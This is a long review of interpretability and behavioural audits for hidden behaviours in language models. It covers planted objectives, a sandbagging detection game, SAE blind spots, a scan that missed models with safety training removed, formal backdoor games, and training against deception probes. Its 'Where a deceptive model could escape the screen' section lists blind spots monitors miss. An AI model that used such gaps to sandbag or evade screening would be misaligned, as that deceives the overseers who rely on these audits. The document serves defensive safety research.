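Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for what is unusual about a model compared with a panel of others. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models at once and interpret it once. To audit a fifth model, they run all five on the same text and fit a linear map *D* that predicts the new model's activation *h* from the panel's features *z*. What the map cannot predict is the residual:

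$$r = h - Dz$$

A second, smaller SAE trained on the residual then gives a list of features that the panel does not explain.

The tests used a Mistral model and a Qwen model, each with three planted objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For both models, the planted objective ranked first among the residual features in repeated runs with three random seeds. On the Mistral models, the highest-ranked relevant feature was 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a crosscoder.

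Wu and Che then built a direction from the top six features and subtracted it as the models wrote each token. At a strength of 14, the models still pursued the planted objective in 59% of answers, down from 100%. The rate fell to 5% at 15 and zero at 16. Answers to unrelated control prompts never showed the objective. The suppression sometimes made answers generic, so Wu and Che treat it as a diagnostic test, not a repair.

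These are good results for an auditor who already suspects something. The ranking compared text in which the model pursued the objective with text in which it did not, so the auditor needed prompts that brought the behaviour out. The residual SAE was also trained on those same transcripts, while its two competitors were each trained on 400 million tokens, which may explain some of the difference in rank. A mechanism that every model in the panel shares would not appear in the residual.

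In one test without a planted behaviour, the residual of the unmodified Qwen model contained a group of features for framing politics in terms of law and order. Subtracting them reduced this framing from 100% of the test answers to 42% and left the answers to 100 unrelated prompts essentially unchanged. Since nobody knows all of Qwen's political tendencies, it is impossible to tell from this result how many others the method missed.

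### Searching for deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it hides its abilities during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report a contest between two teams of researchers. A red team prepared five models: two that underperformed on purpose and three that were harmless. Some of the five also had odd but innocent habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models. It had 160 person-hours to work without training the models, then 80 more with training allowed.

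| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's confidence that it was, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Yes, on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%. Still, it wrote after the first phase that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

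Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in a trial game with simpler models, but here it failed. Cedar's mistakes looked natural, while the harmless models often looked suspicious. The team distrusted Yew because it did worse than they expected from a model its size, but Yew was a copy of a small trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. Trying different prompts was no more reliable, since this often raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbaggers.

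Deception probes did better, scoring clearly higher on Cedar than on the trusted model across many tasks, but the blue team did not trust them enough to change its verdict. This resembles the tool-to-agent gap, except that people were using the tool instead of an agent. Their caution was partly justified, because double negatives also raised the probes' scores. The team had checked its probes by telling each model to underperform and seeing whether the score rose. Oak's probe failed this positive control, so the team ignored it, and analysis after the game confirmed that the probe did not work.

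The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct solution to a test question and measure how much its score rose. Cedar's scores jumped, which exposed its sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but a later test raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Some harmless models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on one science test, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found some suspicious features, but they could not tell whether a team without the answers would have avoided false alarms.

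Five models are too few to give usable error rates. But the game included harmless models, which AuditBench does not, and in the first phase the blue team wrongly flagged all three. Auditors with high success rates on models with planted behaviors may therefore also flag many harmless ones.

### How far planted models resemble real ones

A planted model usually acquires its behaviour from a short burst of training on one subject, and this leaves traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 planted models with their originals on random web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. (This is the Activation Difference Lens, which performed as well as a crosscoder in an earlier comparison.)

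The average difference was enough to reveal the subject of the training. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, it translated into words such as "Culinary", and steering with it produced text like the training documents. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to training data that all shares one theme. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the behaviour less well.

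Real dangerous behaviour may leave no such trace if it emerges from long and varied training. Tests on models with planted behaviour would then overstate what internal tools can do. Szablewski and colleagues examined this by using seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that every version of a quirk appeared about equally often, then tried four internal tools on 61 models.

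The results varied widely with how the quirk was planted. The most realistic method added the quirk to the model's original preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The resulting models were among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk were also hard to read. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 16% of the time on average, compared with 41% for models that had learned it directly. The figure fell to about 6% when the imitated model had learned the quirk through preference training. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

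Mixing in unrelated data was a less dependable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to identify in two and easier in two, and it made no real difference in four. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But the results show that two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how much their internals reveal.

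Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measured how closely models with planted behaviours still resembled their originals in knowledge, conversation, reasoning style and activations. In a sample of 80 of Pando's models, conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the originals'. Their written reasoning scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means a judge cannot tell it from the originals'. Preference training on the same hidden rules reversed much of this damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain Pando's poor results for the logit lens.

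The evidence is mixed on whether more natural models are harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted medical biases in copies of Llama 3.1 8B and audited 163 of them. Among models with a bias about patients' race, a tool similar to the logit lens found more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it found less of the bias in those that were better at conversation (−0.40). The researchers do not claim that realism itself caused these correlations.

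A sensitivity measured on one set of planted models holds only for that training method, kind of behaviour and base model, so an auditor can't lower it by a fixed amount to estimate the sensitivity on real models. An auditor can get a more realistic range by testing on several training methods, including ones known to produce hard cases, and reporting the worst result along with the average.

### What laboratories do before release

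Developers publish their own audits in system cards, long reports released with new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output.

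Internal analysis later became a regular part of the assessment. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that repeatedly sampled transcripts from the later part of training and used SAE features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The pipeline resembles the first stage of a screen, with transcripts as the candidates, but the features were chosen for concepts Anthropic already had in mind.

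Anthropic used both internal and behavioural evidence to assess Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It judged the model's alignment roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview. Internal signs that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive helped to interpret a problem that was already visible, which is easier than finding a hidden one.

Outside readers have questioned how much confidence such verdicts deserve. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* calls that card thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some of its conclusions are stronger than its methods allow. One objection is that most of the evaluators were models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The stages of a screen can share errors in a similar way.

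To judge a clean result, a reader would need the audit's miss rate, which is the share of planted behaviours that the same people would miss with the same tools and working time. It is unclear whether any frontier laboratory has published a miss rate for its release audits. Even if auditors found all 14 of 14 independent planted behaviours in a test, the rule for clean samples would still allow a miss rate of up to 19%. That limit would apply only to behaviours planted in the same way.

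## Where a deceptive model could escape the screen

A miss rate measured on models with planted behaviours is an average over the behaviours that researchers chose to plant. It is a reasonable guide to chance misses, which are spread across many different mechanisms. It can be badly wrong for a deceptive model, which behaves well when it seems to be under test and badly elsewhere, because such a model escapes if the screen cannot detect the one kind of dangerous mechanism it has.

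### Average and worst-case error

Suppose an auditor tests a screen on five kinds of planted mechanism, with 100 examples of each. The screen catches 98 examples of each of the first four kinds, but only 3 of the fifth. Its average sensitivity is 79%, but a model whose only dangerous mechanism is of the fifth kind gets through 97% of the time.

If kind *k* makes up a share $w_k$ of the test cases and the screen has sensitivity $S_k$ for it, the average and the worst case are

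$$S_{\text{average}} = \sum_k w_k S_k, \qquad S_{\text{worst}} = \min_k S_k$$

In a serial screen, if one stage always misses features of kind $k$, $S_k$ is zero however many stages follow. In the earlier example of a million features, the gradient score missed 10% of the dangerous ones. If those misses are random, every dangerous feature has a 90% chance of reaching the next stage, but if the score always misses features whose effect the gradient underestimates, none of those features will reach it.

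If a developer retrains every version that the screen flags and releases the first one that passes, the process selects for problems that the screen cannot detect. This happens even if the model does not plan to evade the screen.

Backdoors are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a secret trigger. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it. *SoK* also tested selected defences on harder datasets and against such attackers, and they performed substantially worse.

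### Repeated attempts

Even a very low miss rate adds up. If a screen catches each independent attempt with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

To keep that chance down to 5%, the screen would have to catch 99.97% of attempts. An attempt could be a new version of a model that a developer submits for release, or a conversation in which a deployed model tries to do something harmful. On a large service, 200 such conversations could happen very quickly.

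The developer's response to a catch matters as much as the miss rate. The calculation assumes that the developer carries on after each catch. If the developer halted everything at the first catch, an attempt could succeed only before then, and the chance of that is 1%.

It also assumes that the attempts are independent. The 1% miss rate could come entirely from one kind of attempt that the screen never catches. In that case, 200 attempts of that kind would all succeed, and 200 of any other kind would all fail.

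### Five blind spots

The table lists five ways a staged screen could miss a whole kind of mechanism. The measurements in the last column are proposals, not established tests.

| Blind spot | Stage that it defeats | How to measure the gap with planted models |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions absent from the test prompts | Every stage that uses those prompts | One team plants triggers, another writes the prompts without knowing them, and the auditor counts how many triggers the prompts set off |
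| Effects spread thinly over many parts | First ranking, which scores parts one at a time | Compare the parts' separate scores with the effect of patching them all together |
| Concepts missing from the feature dictionary | First ranking, which has no candidate to score | Run the model on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations and see whether the planted behaviour survives |
| Parts shared with harmless functions | Counter-screens and tests for general damage | Count the known dangerous features that these tests reject |
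| Backup pathways | Ablation | Ablate each known pathway alone, then all of them together |

Missing conditions are the most serious gap because a condition absent from one stage is usually absent from all of them. Steering is a partial exception, since it can switch on a feature without the condition that normally activates it. But this works only if the feature is in the SAE's dictionary, and an SAE trained on text without the condition is unlikely to have learned it.

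*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of a thinly spread effect from logic. A formula of *n* yes-or-no variables has a backdoor on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate (a single logical step) receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so an auditor who looked for gates in an unusual state would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, because one part of the new version is active on only 1 in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs, or about one in a million with 21 variables.

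An auditor can divide the model in several ways, for instance into neurons and then into SAE features, and repeat the ranking each time. Patching several low-scoring parts at once also helps, although effects of opposite sign can cancel out.

Parts of a model often serve several purposes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. A part that carries a dangerous mechanism may therefore be active mostly during harmless tasks, and a counter-screen that rejects anything active on harmless prompts would reject it. Ablating the part would also harm unrelated abilities, which an auditor could mistake for general damage. It is safer to list such parts separately and compare how strongly they affect dangerous and harmless behaviour.

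Single ablations miss a cause when a backup pathway compensates for the ablated one. A behaviour can also return through other routes after training has suppressed the first, as happened in BLOCK-EM. An auditor who has found one pathway should therefore remove it and run the screen again.

### How much SAEs leave out

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of the variation in a model's activations that it reproduces. A high share can hide large gaps, as Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variation lay along a single direction, because a few activations were far larger than the others. An SAE can therefore get an excellent score by reproducing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reproduces everything else much less accurately.

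If the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variation, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w}$$

In GPT-2, *w* is 97%, and the SAE left about 0.4% of the variation unexplained overall. Dividing that 0.4% by the remaining 3% gives about 13%, close to the 14% that Delisle and Tan measured directly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B were the most extreme case, explaining 99.96% of the variation overall but leaving 33% unexplained outside the dominant direction. Across the models, the unexplained share outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33%.

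These dictionaries were small and trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Delisle and Tan also checked dictionaries that other groups had released. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% larger than the overall error. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the overall error. A small difference means the published error figure is fair, but the dictionary may still be incomplete.

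The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of features. In the five most affected models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 features with the largest ablation effects and looked for matches in an SAE trained with a different seed. On average, 43 to 48 of the 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A shortlist based on those effects would consist mostly of features that exist in only one SAE.

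Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE fixed most of this problem. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. Removing the direction did less to reduce the unexplained share of variation, which fell by a third in Qwen, to about 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models. An auditor with an existing dictionary can get a similar improvement in the ranking without retraining by leaving out features that partly align with the dominant direction.

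The variation an SAE leaves unexplained is not necessarily made up of missing concepts. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split an SAE's error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activation and a part that it cannot, then trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well, and its features were harder to interpret, so that part may contain fewer concepts that a larger dictionary would pick up.

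Training an SAE on text from a single field can narrow the gap. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that such SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. For example, an auditor worried about sabotage in software could train an SAE on code. This helps only if the auditor already has a subject in mind.

### A scan that missed two altered models

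An August 2026 study shows how a whole kind of change can escape a scan of activations. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a quick test for whether somebody has removed a model's safety training. For its main measure, the scan gives the model 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. It finds the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, then measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

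$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Each $\mu$ is a group's average position along the direction, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within the groups. The scan uses the layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model that best separates the groups. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, and one below 2 is critical.

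Messenger tested 14 models, including five that other people had altered to stop them refusing requests. The table gives the results for those five and for two of the originals. The last column shows the share of 20 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Separation | Result | Compliance |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.67 | Pass | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, edited weights | 3.33 | Warning | 93% |
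| Llama 3.1 8B, "uncensored" fine-tune | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.66 | Pass | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, edited weights | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | Critical | 95% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 | 1.38 | Critical | 82% |

The scan caught three of the five altered models. The two misses were not due to chance, so reporting a sensitivity of 60% would be misleading. Messenger remeasured the separation in both missed models at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through, and neither model stood out. The fine-tuned Llama's separation never fell below 4.01. The edited Gemma's dropped to 3.12 at one layer, but the original Gemma's dropped to 3.21 at the same layer, so a threshold that reliably flagged the edited version would flag the original too.

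A second test compares the direction in a suspect model with the direction in a clean original. A model fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger says this test caught the edited Gemma. But the average similarity across layers was 0.83 and the separation had changed by only about 15%, so the model should have passed under the stated rule. The similarity fell to 0.70 at some layers, so a rule based on the lowest similarity at any layer would flag the model. An auditor would first need to check how often that rule flagged harmless fine-tunes. The fine-tuned Llama passed both tests.

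Neither of these models was scheming. They answered nearly all the harmful requests openly, so simple questioning exposed what the scan had missed. Messenger recommends behavioural tests for any model that passes the scan. A deceptive model that the scan missed in the same way would be harder to catch, because it might refuse the harmful requests during the test.

### A formal game about backdoors

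Whether an ideal defender could always catch a hidden behaviour is partly a mathematical question. Christiano and colleagues study it as a game between an attacker and a defender, who both know which class of functions is in play. Each function answers 0 or 1 for any input. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function *f* from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks one input as the trigger, $x^*$.
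3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function in full and must work out which pair it is.

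The defender therefore judges one input at a time, as a monitor does when a model is in use. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had built backdoors that no efficient defender can find by examining only the model. A feature screen attempts that harder task, because the auditor does not have the trigger.

The random draw is also essential. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing *f*, some choices would make the two cases look exactly alike, and the defender could only guess.

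With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can reliably detect the backdoor if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. To do so, it collects the function's answers on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, uses them to predict how a normal function from the class would answer the suspect input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

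With enough votes, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. If *d* is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, this bound is 0.15%. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the bound is 150%, which provides no guarantee.

Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in the game, because the defender already has the trigger and only has to notice that the answer is unusual for the model. A feature screen is more likely to miss them, since a rarer condition is less likely to appear in the prompts. Large language models also have such a high VC dimension that this bound offers them little protection.

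A defender with limited computing time can still win if the class of functions is easy to learn from examples. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow an even faster method. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives an answer at the end of each path. On random inputs, each test halves the number that continue along a path, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie on an unusually long path. The defender only has to check the length of the path that the suspect input follows. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer.

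The impossibility result covers a much broader class, containing roughly every program of reasonable size. For this class, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with identical behaviour.

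If both assumptions hold, no efficient method can catch every possible backdoor. This does not show that real models contain such backdoors. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a trained network may be obscure in a looser sense. The defender in the proof sees only the finished function. Someone with the secret key used to build it could easily spot the trigger, so the researchers suggest that access to a model's training process and data might make detection possible.

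A follow-up paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026), describes one case where this barrier disappears, in which the attacker can influence training only through the labels on examples. Any rule for when to misbehave that training installs must then have been learned from those examples, so a defender with equally many representative examples can learn it the same way. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was very hard to learn, both sides did no better than guessing.

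Kaneko's result covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which the auditor of an unfamiliar model lacks. The result also does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly.

Christiano and colleagues offer backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They point out that the conditions for bad behaviour in that case come from the model's design and training data rather than from a randomly chosen trigger. A defence that relies on learning might also fail, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They expect mechanistic defences to carry over better, but few exist.

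### Which defences have evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguard is to use tests based on different principles. Twenty direct requests exposed the two models that Messenger's scan missed, and in the sandbagging game, fine-tuning on a correct answer exposed a model whose transcripts had looked natural. But the models for each test need to be chosen independently of the other tests' results. If Messenger had questioned only the models that failed the scan, both altered models would still have passed.

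Choosing the test at random can help against a mechanism that evades one particular method. Suppose an auditor has three first-pass methods, each of which misses a different kind of mechanism and catches the other two. If the auditor always uses the same method, one kind always escapes. Choosing a method at random for each audit catches each kind two-thirds of the time, and running all three catches every kind every time. Randomising is therefore useful when running all three would take too much compute, but it doesn't help against a mechanism that all three miss.

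Keeping prompts undisclosed prevents a developer from tuning a model to pass them, deliberately or by accident. The model may still identify them as tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done with some, judging by its activations. Nobody seems to have measured how much randomised or undisclosed tests improve a feature screen.

Randomly checking rejected features is statistically sound, but if only a handful among a million are dangerous, an auditor would need to check hundreds of thousands to be likely to find one. The checks also use the same dictionary as the screen, so they cannot find a concept the dictionary lacks. They usually use the same prompts too, in which case they cannot reproduce a condition missing from those prompts.

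Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved during training, has had mixed results. Such a comparison led Wang and colleagues to the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Messenger's comparison clearly detected the edited Llama, whose harmful-content direction had a similarity of only 0.55 to the original's, but it missed the fine-tuned one. The auditor also needs a checkpoint from before the problem began. A series of checkpoints makes a sudden change easier to see, but a mechanism present from the start would not stand out.

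### Keeping the screen out of training

A March 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains with a worked example why developers should hold tests back from training. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Among the models that pass, the odds are

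$$\frac{\text{aligned}}{\text{misaligned}} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.90 \times 0.10} = 1$$

so half of them are aligned. This remains true if the developer throws away each model that fails and tries another method until one passes, which takes five or six models on average.

If the developer instead trains a model to pass the test, the chance that a passing model is aligned could stay near 10%. The example assumes that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, so training would probably make that change and leave the model misaligned.

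According to a footnote to the post, a few decent, independent detectors could together be as good as one very good one. With two tests as good as the first, a model that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned. But if only 1% of methods work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes a single test has just a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should use some measures in training and hold others in reserve.

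Experiments support caution about training with internal measures, but not a complete ban. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, found that training against a deception detector can produce either honesty or concealment. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends partly on whether the probe is updated as the model changes. When the researchers trained models against a fixed probe, the probe's score improved but the models kept complying with harmful requests. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell. In a similar experiment, Qwen3-14B's score for honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

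The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models, and these detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as probes on the original models. An auditor could therefore still screen such a model by training a new probe. It is unclear from the paper whether the result would hold under stronger training pressure. The models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused outright, and often reinterpreted the request as something innocent or wrote garbled text.

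*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a lie detector to help label the training data, but does not use the detector's score as a direct penalty on the model. The detector still influences training, so an auditor should keep a separate detector for the final test.

A probe can also become unreliable when nobody trains against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a case in which a deception probe fell below chance after reinforcement learning that never used the probe. Refitting the probe may not help. In one of the paper's own tests, a refitted probe and one kept fixed were both perfect on held-out examples from the usual setting. On a different set of trials, the refitted probe scored 0.08 and the fixed one 0.986, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors should repeat their positive controls after each substantial round of training and include cases unlike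 those used to fit the probe.

All of these defences are difficult to test on real deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, which must be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. A false answer does not prove deception, for instance, because the model may be mistaken. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and judge them useful but probably insufficient on their own.
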